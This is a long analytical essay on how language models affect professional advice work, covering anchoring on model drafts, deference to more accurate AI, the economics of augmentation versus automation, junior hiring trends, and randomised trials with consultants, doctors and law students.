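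A less experienced reader could not have known from the first answer that the rest existed. Balisagar therefore wants senior experts to review the questions that staff put to the model as well as its answers. He accepts the objection that supervision has always meant asking what the junior missed, but replies that experienced supervisors learned to spot gaps from signs that no longer appear.

An analyst who invents a source may also be fired, and a supervisor learns over several projects which analysts to trust with what. A model cannot be fired, and its supplier may replace it with a new version that makes different mistakes. But juniors get tired, hide errors and copy last year's report, so supervising people has never worked as well as this comparison suggests. Databases and templates, like models, cannot explain their output, but advisers rely on them because identifiable people wrote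 and tested them and because they give the same result each time.

The adviser who signs the advice remains accountable for it, as bar associations and the Academy of Experts both insist, so the client keeps the same legal protection whatever tool the adviser used. A model cannot be held accountable, but neither can a spreadsheet, so this objection is weaker than it first appears.

That protection only helps with errors that somebody discovers, and clients often cannot judge what they bought. It also compensates clients for bad advice but does not improve the advice. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case that Balisagar discusses, a damages expert had used an AI tool to cross-check his calculations. He could not explain what he had asked it or how it reached its figures, and the court found his testimony unreliable. Although he was fully accountable for his evidence, it did not help the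 party that paid for it.

### A fluent first draft

Winders describes a five-year-old who confidently explained that dogs urinate through their toes, because his father had told him so and he had trusted the answer. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer anchoring. The best evidence on how it affects professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can grade the answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% and the others 85%, a gap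 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without a model, so some of the gap reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was a simulation and not a language model, but the experiment is relevant because it shows how readers respond to confident advice.

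Balisagar's remedy is to form a provisional view before consulting the model. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) supports this with computer simulations in which simulated people and AI systems took turns searching for good solutions. The pair did better when a strong human went first and the AI refined the result than when the order was reversed.

A randomised trial with real doctors, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same. In it, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own before seeing the model's scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is unlikely to be chance.

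These results are consistent if we take into account the quality of the model's answers. The model alone averaged 87% on these cases, so doctors who moved towards its answer were usually moving in the right direction. The cases were also complete written descriptions, which suit a model. An adviser who learned the most important facts in a conversation with the client's sales manager is in a much worse position to start from the model's draft.

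Winders allows one use that avoids anchoring. Once a lawyer has written a brief, or most of one, a tool may mark up its grammar, passive phrases and adjectives. Winders thinks the tool cannot mislead the lawyer, who knows what the brief needs to convey and can reject any suggestion. The same reasoning covers asking a model for the best objections to a finished draft, because by then the adviser has done the research and can tell a serious objection from a silly one.

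A model's approval of a finished draft is worth much less than an answer it gives without seeing the draft. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined this effect in models from five developers and found that a clinician's input could make the recommendations better or worse. An adviser who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask the model the same question in a new conversation, without the draft, and compare the two answers.

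### When the model is the better judge

All this assumes that the adviser's own judgement is worth protecting. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange considers the harder case, in which a system is reliably more accurate than the expert. According to the view he calls AI preemptionism, the expert should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict, because mixing in a less reliable opinion only lowers accuracy.

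A calculation shows why this is tempting. Say a model gets 85% of yes-or-no questions right and an adviser gets 75%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on

0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 32.5% of the questions.

An adviser who always follows the model scores 85%, compared with 80% for one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with it. Overruling the model raises the score only if the adviser is right in more than half of the cases they overrule, and on these figures they are right in about 35% of all disagreements. But if the adviser overruled it on 5% of questions, where the client had told them something the model was not given, and was right four times out of five, the score would rise to 85 + 4 − 1 = 88%.

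Lange's own proposal is similar. He wants experts to treat the output of a proven system as a weighty reason alongside their own reasons. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations: the question lies outside the system's tested field, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the expert has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. He thinks few current systems have earned even this default. Consultants and lawyers are often in the last situation because clients tell them things in confidence or in passing, though this matters much less often for routine questions such as how to depreciate a van.

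If a model's answers are sometimes better than the adviser's, refusing to use it can make the advice worse as well as more expensive. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75%, seven to ten points below those who used a model. When doctors consulted the model after giving their own answer, their decisions on diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and worsened in 8%. If legal or financial advice works the same way, an adviser who refuses to use a model out of loyalty to the client may give that client worse advice. Balisagar expects parties to ask one day why an expert did not use such tools, although he thinks it is too early to raise the question. Burns compares her practice to that of the craftsmen who made custom windows for her old house. That approach suits some clients, but others need only adequate work.

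### Could the adviser defend it without the tool?

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), an essay mainly about education, asks whether people who delegate work to AI can still understand it, defend it, revise it and take responsibility for it. For an adviser, the practical test is whether they could defend the advice under questioning without the model. Expert witnesses actually face such questioning. Others can imagine the client's most sceptical director asking where a figure came from, which alternatives the adviser rejected, and what fact would change the conclusion. The test allows notes and source documents but not the model.

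The adviser need not have done every step by hand. A consultant can defend a calculation that a model coded if they can explain its assumptions and have checked it against known results. In the heat-pump study, a consultant who interviewed the installers can explain why the client might win 5% of buyers rather than 2%, but one who took the 5% from a model's spreadsheet cannot.

Confident people can pass this test while being wrong, and consulting a model seems to make people more confident. So a colleague who has not seen the model's draft should ask the questions before the client does. A tax adviser would probably pass easily if the model's letter were about a relief they had claimed for clients for years. If it were about a type of foreign trust they had never handled, they would need to read the rules first.

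## Does a model add to expertise or replace it?

Clients may pay less for a report, even if the adviser can defend every figure in it, because a model can now produce most of the pages. The usual reply is the augmentation argument, that a model takes over the routine work and so makes the expert's judgement more valuable. Economists have spelled out when this would be true.

Economists call two things complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if it lowers that demand. Cheaper flights, for example, raise demand for hotels and lower demand for trains on the same route. A model augments an adviser's work if the two are complements. It automates a task if it does the task in the adviser's place, so the model and the adviser are substitutes for that task.

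A model therefore augments advisers only if clients still need something that advisers supply better. That skill or service must be scarce, because clients pay little for what anyone can do. It must also be hard to separate from the rest of the job, or clients will buy the two parts from different sellers. For advisers as a group to keep as much work as before, clients must also buy more advice when it gets cheaper.

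### Cheap analysis and scarce judgement

The labour economist David Autor argued in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could extend expertise by letting people with basic professional training make high-stakes decisions that only elite experts make now. This would help paralegals, but the benefit to lawyers is less clear.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give another reason to expect collaboration. A tool that replaces an expert has to work almost flawlessly, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up values, but a tool that helps an expert can work much less well and still be useful, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. Collaboration also depends on how the tool is designed. Autor and James Manyika of Google, in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025), describe software that reads chest X-rays.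 When its diagnosis differed from the radiologist's, she could only accept it or keep her own, and had no way to use the software to work towards a third.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have long argued that AI makes prediction cheap and so raises the value of judgement. Their paper *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) divides an expert's contribution into implementation skill, opportunity judgement and payoff judgement. In the heat-pump study, building the spreadsheet takes implementation skill. Noticing that nobody has asked who will repair the pumps takes opportunity judgement, the ability to see where the work could be better. Knowing whether to enter the market, given a 2% share of buyers, takes payoff judgement, the ability to choose the right action once the facts are in.

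In their theory, a worker improves a piece of work round by round. In each round the worker spots an opportunity with probability γ, and the process ends when they spot none. If each improvement is worth M after the cost of the effort, the whole process is worth

V = γ × M / (1 − γ).

Suppose M, the value of an improvement, is €1,000. An adviser with γ = 0.5 then produces €1,000 of value and one with γ = 0.8 produces €4,000. A tool that raises M to €1,500 adds €500 for the weaker adviser and €2,000 for the stronger one, so the gap between them grows from €3,000 to €4,500. The augmentation argument in its purest form is that a tool adds more value for advisers who see more to do.

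Payoff judgement, or knowing what to do with a diagnosis, is a less certain complement to a model. It is worth more when the diagnosis is more accurate, but people put in less effort when a tool helps them. If their effort falls so much that the diagnosis gets worse, payoff judgement is worth less.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tool does not raise γ. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement, and an adviser who asks a model what a sceptical board member would object to is using it for such judgement. If the tool also raises the weaker adviser's γ from 0.5 to 0.7, that adviser produces €3,500 and the gap shrinks to €2,500, less than before either of them had the tool. The theory's optimistic conclusion about experts therefore depends on how much judgement the model provides, which is an empirical question.

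### Which tasks the tool takes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two occupations that computers changed from 1980 onwards. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost the parts of their job that took training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves. Both jobs were highly exposed to automation, but they went opposite ways:

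| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They argue that automation changes who is qualified for an occupation. If it removes the simple tasks, only people who can do the hard ones qualify, so pay rises and the occupation shrinks. If it removes the hard tasks, almost anyone can enter, so the occupation grows and pay falls. They found this pattern across 303 US occupations.

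Other evidence supports Autor and Thompson's findings on pay but not on jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries and found that automation predicts wage stagnation and job loss only when it lowers the expertise a job requires. Autor and Thompson, by contrast, found that employment of inventory clerks rose when this happened.

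Advisers would be in a position similar to accounting clerks if a model found the rules and formatted the slides, and to inventory clerks if it wrote the recommendation and left them to collect the data and present the result. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both technologies save labour, but AI also threatens the skill studios pay writers for.

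### A 100-hour engagement

Suppose an engagement takes 100 hours. Juniors spend 60 on research and drafting, and a partner spends 40 on judgement and client contact. A model triples the speed of the research and drafting, so they take 20 hours and the whole job takes 60. The partner's share of the hours rises from 40% to 67%. If every hour costs the same and the price falls in proportion, the client pays 40% less. The example leaves out the time spent checking the model's output, which would reduce the saving.

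The effect on total work depends on how many more engagements clients buy at the lower price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1% cut in price. With a constant elasticity ε, a cut to 60% of the old price multiplies the number of engagements by (1 / 0.6)^ε. With an elasticity of one, clients buy 1.67 engagements for each one they bought before, and

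1.67 × 60 hours = 100 hours,

so total work holds steady. Other elasticities give the following hours, rounded, for each engagement that clients used to buy:

| Elasticity | Engagements (before: 1) | Partner hours (before: 40) | Junior hours (before: 60) | Total hours (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 52 | 26 | 77 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 86 | 43 | 129 |
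| 2.15 | 3.00 | 120 | 60 | 180 |

Partners gain hours if the elasticity of demand is above zero. Juniors lose hours unless clients buy three times as many engagements, which requires an elasticity of about 2.15. A partner and a junior at the same firm can therefore disagree about whether the model augments their work and both be right.

When juniors and partners bill at different rates, demand must be more sensitive to price for total hours to recover. If a junior's hour costs €100 and a partner's €250, the price of the engagement falls by only 25%, from €16,000 to €12,000, because the model speeds up the cheaper junior hours. At a price elasticity of one, total hours then drop to 80, and restoring them would take an elasticity of about 1.8.

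Demand probably responds to price very differently across services. A company that must have its accounts audited once a year won't buy a second audit if the price falls. But small firms and tenants often go without a lawyer because of the cost, so cheaper legal advice could bring in many new clients. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity of demand above one. They concede that without this assumption, the decline in accounting clerks could simply mean that employers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

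More work for advisers is not always good for clients. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that advanced AI will not by default help people get the legal outcomes they want at lower cost, partly because lawyers work against each other. If one side can draft twenty motions in an afternoon, the other side has to pay someone to answer them.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The 100-hour example treats research and judgement as separate blocks. Several economists have recently asked what happens when the tasks depend on one another.

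*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes work as a sequence of steps. It calls a step augmented if a person checks the AI's output, and automated if the output goes unchecked into the next AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps with one check at the end, so it takes the same amount of checking however many steps it contains.

This can push a step to the model even when a person does it better. Take research, market sizing and drafting in the heat-pump study, with invented numbers. The model succeeds at research and at drafting 90% of the time, and at sizing 80%. Each attempt costs 4 hours of prompting and checking, and a failure means starting that attempt again. A consultant can do the sizing by hand in 2 hours, while the model would need 4 / 0.8 = 5 hours on average, so on its own the sizing should stay with the consultant. But that splits the work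 into two AI jobs with a check on each:

4 / 0.9 + 2 + 4 / 0.9 = 10.9 hours.

Giving all three steps to the model in one chain costs

4 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 6.2 hours.

The chain is cheaper as long as the model gets the sizing right more than about 45% of the time. A somewhat better model doesn't change who does the sizing until its accuracy passes that threshold, when the consultant's part disappears all at once. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then reorganise work abruptly. They also found that the steps people already give to AI tend to be next to each other, and that a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do.

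For advice, the calculation's weak point is its assumption that a reviewer catches every failure and can check a long chain of steps as quickly as a short one. In the heat-pump study, the share of buyers the client could win comes in the middle of the chain, and a reader of the finished slides would see only a plausible total. Firms therefore have a financial reason to hide from their own staff the step on which the recommendation depends.

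Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, say that employers pay for jobs, which bundle tasks together. In a weak bundle, a firm can hand one task to a machine and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks loses something, so AI helps the person but doesn't replace them. Notes on a Princeton webinar about this research list what holds a bundle together: the need to coordinate actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that nobody can measure task by task. Radiologists are a common example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but hospitals are hiring record numbers because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

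Some tasks in advisory work depend on each other. A consultant who has phoned the installers, for example, will read the spreadsheet differently from one who hasn't. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when tasks are linked in this way, a worker who hands some of them over has more time for the rest, and that remaining work becomes more valuable. Pay can therefore rise under partial automation, but the worker has to be good at what remains. Freund and Mann (2026) stress in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that wage effects depend on a person's whole set of skills. A lawyer who drafts well but handles clients badly loses income when drafting gets cheap.

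### Who can lose even if experts gain

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that strong bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For example, a consulting partner still needs to understand the research, but a model can now do it under the partner's supervision. The firm then has less reason to employ an associate, even if that reduces the supply of future partners.

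The division of work between model and adviser also shifts, and economists disagree about the direction. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because automating a decision means fixing the judgement in advance, and better tools make flexible judgement more valuable. Demirer and colleagues expect reliable models to complete longer chains of tasks with fewer checks. Both could be right about different work. If a client can write down what counts as a good answer, such as the lowest lawful tax bill on a simple return, a better model can do the whole job. But somebody has to talk to the heat-pump company's owners if they have never said how much risk they will accept.

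The client may also drop the adviser. A company with the same model can do the 20 hours of research and drafting itself and buy only the partner's 40 hours, or decide it doesn't need those either. Licences slow this down in law and audit. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that people and firms who practise law without a licence risk fines and criminal charges. In audit, banks and regulators rely on the accountant's signature. Management consultants have no such protection. Large clients have stayed but have begun to bargain. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported in August that companies were pressing Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms for savings.

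Finally, a tool that helps weaker advisers more than stronger ones reduces what clients will pay for the stronger ones. Acemoglu and colleagues call this expertise-levelling and note that it creates losers as well as winners. There are signs of it in freelance markets. Nielsen's *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity* describes data on 2.26 million contracts, in which employers in categories exposed to AI now give 7.8% less weight to a freelancer's experience and skills and 1.1% more to price. Freelance contracts usually cover a defined piece of work, so most are weak bundles, and the effect on a firm's long-standing tax adviser is likely to be smaller.

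The levelling effect may not last. Agrawal and colleagues expect inequality to fall while tools replace implementation skill, then rise again as differences in judgement start to matter more. Benzell and Myers (2026) find the same pattern in many of the cases they study in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. An experienced adviser may therefore earn less for some time, and one who retires in five years may not see the recovery.

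### The Turing Trap and AI that favours workers

Whether a model adds to expertise or replaces it depends partly on what firms and developers choose to build, as the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge can't tell it from a person. In Brynjolfsson's view, developers who take this as their goal build substitutes for workers, who then lose bargaining power, while those who control the machines gain wealth and power. He argued that workers whom the machines assist remain indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. He thought that technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to automate, in part because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

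Acemoglu and colleagues apply a stricter standard to this argument. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Tools that speed up existing tasks don't clearly qualify, because more output can push prices down. Neither do expertise-levelling tools. They count only technologies that create new tasks, for which people need new expertise, as unambiguously pro-worker.

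They illustrate the difference with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can follow, so airlines stop paying for trained mechanics. The second suggests tests, does the paperwork and helps trained mechanics with difficult faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone can do yet. A consultancy could similarly buy a tool that writes the recommendation from a client's files, buy one that helps its consultants test what would happen if a competitor cut prices, or use models to offer advice that was previously too expensive to produce, such as checking all of a client's supplier contracts each month.

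The three economists think the market won't provide enough pro-worker AI, because leading firms see more profit in automation and because AI researchers prize machines that surpass people at everything. They discuss nine policy directions, including a tax code that doesn't favour machines, stronger competition, protection for workers whose expertise goes into AI systems, and looser licensing rules. Looser licensing would presumably let a less qualified person with a good tool do work now reserved for lawyers or accountants, so "pro-worker" policies don't necessarily favour every expert.

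Gans replied in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he could not tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. He wants technology whose benefits exceed its costs and, all else being the same, more equal outcomes. His objection is strong in advisory work, where a tool can make an adviser's skill less valuable and still help thousands of people who could never afford the adviser. Any answer to what professionals should do has to count the client's benefit as well as the value of the expertise.

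### What has happened to hiring

Some large firms have cut back on juniors. The Big Four firm PwC planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs in the UK (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the firm's US arm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. But in October, the chief executive of PwC UK expected the hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Firms like PwC sell AI advice, so they have a reason to present a hiring cut as a sign that they are ahead on AI.

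Official US figures for accounting seem to fit the bundle theory. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% chance that accountants and auditors would lose their work to machines. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% growth in their number through 2034, but a 6% fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. These are forecasts, and the figures from Autor and Thompson show that the clerks' decline began decades before language models.

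The argument that AI will create more work for lawyers rather than replace them goes further than the data support. In the Washington Post article *AI won't replace lawyers. It will create more of them*, Charlotin (2026) says that predictions of replacement rely on an engineer's picture of law, in which applying a rule to the facts produces an answer. He may be right about that, but whether more legal work means more lawyers depends on how much clients buy as prices fall and how many hours each matter takes.

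Researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced junior employment across the economy. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews the dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell substantially in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. But jobs that can use AI can often be done from home, and Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for this. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues see the recession as the main cause of the weaker junior job market. Using data from 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that job postings fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than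 for seniors.

Rising interest rates may also explain falling job postings, especially in professional services. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that occupations highly exposed to AI cluster in sectors sensitive to interest rates, including professional services. Postings for these jobs began falling before ChatGPT appeared, around the time the US Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply. Junior and senior postings have since fallen roughly in parallel. A drop in graduate consulting jobs since 2022 therefore can't be attributed to AI on timing alone.

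Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't gives stronger evidence of cause. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in adopting firms, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. In software, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) also reports causal evidence that firms adopting AI coding tools hired fewer early-career engineers, with no increase in departures. The people they did not hire may have found work at smaller employers or in other technical jobs. Advisory firms may not follow the same pattern, because code can be tested and is easier to check than advice.

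Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms by post and online in mid-2026. About a third of the firms were in knowledge-intensive services such as tax advice. More than 60% expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected a decrease and 10% an increase. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would raise demand for experienced people. On balance, these managers expected the reverse, although their outlook was better for experienced staff than for juniors.

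The survey also included an experiment. Half the managers imagined a lasting need for extra staff to do standardised junior work, such as simple research. The others imagined the same need for junior work that required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for complex work. These answers were hypothetical, and managers might decide differently when actually hiring. But both groups were considering entry-level staff, so the difference came from the type of work rather than the employee's rank.

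## What happened when professionals did the same tasks with and without a model?

Randomised trials are stronger evidence of what a model does to professional work than managers' forecasts or users' opinions. They give similar people the same task and decide by lottery who can use a model. Keen or able people can't choose their own group, so a large gap between the groups almost certainly comes from the tool. Researchers have run such trials with consultants, law students and doctors. Most participants worked faster with a model and produced work that graders preferred. Accuracy improved less reliably, and in the largest trial it fell sharply on one kind of task.

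### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

That trial, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that hires about 1% of applicants. It included 758 consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial consulting roles at the firm. Just over half had been there for a year or less. Participants who made an honest effort earned credit towards their annual bonus, except for the bottom 5% of performers, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%.

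Every consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups. One group continued without AI, another could use GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. The study used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, which was then the most capable model on sale.

About half the participants, 385 people, did tasks for a fictional footwear company. They answered 18 questions that took a new shoe from idea to launch. They proposed at least ten ideas for shoes for a neglected market, divided customers into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a memo to motivate staff. Three business-school students marked each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether its author had used AI.

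Consultants without the model scored 4.4 on average. Those with GPT-4 scored 5.7, and those who also had the prompting guide scored 5.9, so the model raised scores by about 32%. Consultants with the model also completed 12.2% more of the questions and worked 25.1% faster, reaching the last question in a little over an hour instead of 84 minutes.

Many articles give the quality gain as 40%. That number comes from the September 2023 working paper, which Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, announced in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. The version that *Organization Science* published in 2026 has a lower figure.

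Percentage gains on a 1-to-10 mark are hard to interpret. When GPT-4 did the marking, its users' advantage shrank to between 17% and 19%, even though the gain in points was almost the same, mainly because it marked the unaided answers higher, at 7.1. Design students with footwear experience marked all 18 questions again and put the advantage at 36% to 39%, but it was only 12% to 14% when design students rated the creativity of single shoe ideas. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen GPT-4 user would outscore a randomly chosen unaided consultant about 93% of the time, which is a more meaningful comparison.

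That is a very large effect, but the researchers chose the tasks after checking that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts. The result therefore measures how much a model helps with work it already does well.

### A business case chosen to defeat the model

The other 373 consultants got a case modelled on those that BCG uses in job interviews. Each had to write a memo to the chief executive of a fictional company, recommending the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet of financial data looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed how a careful reader would interpret the figures. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions, the spreadsheet and the notes, it reached the wrong conclusion.

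| | No model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taken together, the consultants with GPT-4 were wrong about 35% of the time, more than double the 15.5% error rate of those without it. The work was familiar, they had money at stake, and they were free to ignore the model's answer.

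The prompting guide, which had helped a little on the shoe task, seems to have lowered accuracy on this one. Accuracy was 70.6% without the guide and 60% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. Consultants who had the guide also finished sooner, which fits the idea that training in prompts made them trust the model more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

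The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who buys advice. Other BCG consultants and business students graded the memos for coherence without being told which brand was correct, so they were in roughly the same position as a client. Memos with the right answer written without the model scored about 6.0, while memos with the wrong answer written with GPT-4 scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1. Only 105 memos in the experiment were wrong, so the scores for wrong memos are imprecise, but a reader who judged by the quality of the argument would often have preferred the wrong recommendation.

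The group that finished fastest wrote the most coherent memos and was wrong most often. This is the problem Balisagar described, in which a model's polished writing hides weak work. The group's short working time was a warning sign, but a client who saw only the memo would not know about it and would find the argument convincing.

Small savings don't make up for this when a lot depends on the answer. The invented 100-hour engagement cost €16,000, so a model that cut the bill by a quarter would save the client €4,000. Suppose a wrong recommendation costs that client €1 million. If the engagement contains a trap like the one in the brand case, the model adds

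0.19 × €1,000,000 = €190,000

of expected loss. The saving covers this only if fewer than about one engagement in fifty contains such a trap. The sum ignores any improvement in the quality of the other engagements, and it would look very different for a client with €20,000 at stake.

Nobody knows how common such traps are. BCG and the researchers tested only one, and according to One Useful Thing they had difficulty designing a task that people would reliably do better than the model. The 19 points are therefore an estimate of the damage when an adviser meets a trap, not of how often that happens. Today's models are far better than the GPT-4 of April 2023, and many would probably read the interview notes correctly. A trial with one of them might well show a gain on the same case, although a different case could then be a trap.

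### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the line between tasks that people do better with a model and tasks that they do worse with one. It is jagged because it doesn't follow human ideas of difficulty. In Mollick's example, most people would find a sonnet harder to write than a poem of exactly 50 words, but GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept missing the word count because it processed text in tokens, not words.

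A model's uneven ability matters because people judge how well someone will do one task by how well they did another. If a junior analyst writes an excellent market summary, a manager can reasonably expect a decent spreadsheet too, because the two skills tend to go together in people. That inference fails with a model, so users who see it do several hard tasks well stop checking before they reach one it does badly.

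A single assignment can also include tasks on both sides of the frontier. In the brand case, GPT-4 could not choose the right brand, but it could easily write a persuasive memo about the choice. In the heat-pump study, a model might summarise forty interviews faultlessly but miss that one installer's remark about repairs undermines the sales forecast, even though both steps look like reading interview notes.

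New models can handle more tasks, but advisers who learned by trial and error where last year's model failed have to learn the limits again. Users can sometimes tell where a model helps. Law students in a trial of GPT-4 correctly guessed, before they saw any grades, which tasks it had helped with most. However, none of their tasks was designed to make the model fail, and people probably judge a tool's ordinary strengths better than its occasional serious failures.

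### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Some of the BCG consultants did well on both kinds of task, and Mollick wrote in 2023 that they worked in one of two ways, which he called centaur and cyborg. A centaur divides the work cleanly with the model, for instance by choosing the statistical method and leaving the charts to the model. A cyborg mixes their own work with the model's throughout, perhaps starting a sentence for the model to finish and then rewriting the result.

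The team later analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and the 244 consultants who had it for the brand case. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, put 60% of these consultants among the cyborgs and only 14% among the centaurs. The remaining 27% did neither. They gave the model the data and the instructions, then accepted what came back with few or no changes, and the researchers call them self-automators. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

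Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Walsh writes in *3 ways to use AI* that they tended to ask the model narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth. Cyborgs' memos were as persuasive as centaurs' but less often correct. Self-automators' memos were both less persuasive and less often correct than centaurs'.

The cyborgs made errors even though many of them did what careful users are supposed to do. They broke the problem into parts, pointed out contradictions and asked the model to check its own work. Sometimes the model confidently defended the wrong answer, and they believed it. Questioning a model at length is therefore a poor substitute for reading the interview notes, which changes the advice that Mollick drew from the experiment in 2023, when both styles looked safe.

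The study didn't assign consultants to a working style, so the centaurs, who numbered only about 34, may have been better analysts who needed less help. The ranking also compares only people who used the model, so a firm can't infer from it that a centaur does better than a consultant without one. Only a trial that assigned people to a way of working could settle that.

The 27% share of self-automators is probably a low estimate for ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that these were diligent people who knew researchers were watching them. More people might paste in the files and hope the output is right when slides are due the next morning.

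### Law students with GPT-4

Early evidence from law showed that using a model saved a lot of time and changed the quality of the work little. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned 60 students at the University of Minnesota to do four legal tasks with or without GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. The students had several hours of training with the model beforehand, and the graders did not know who had used it.

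| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 | Change in time with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
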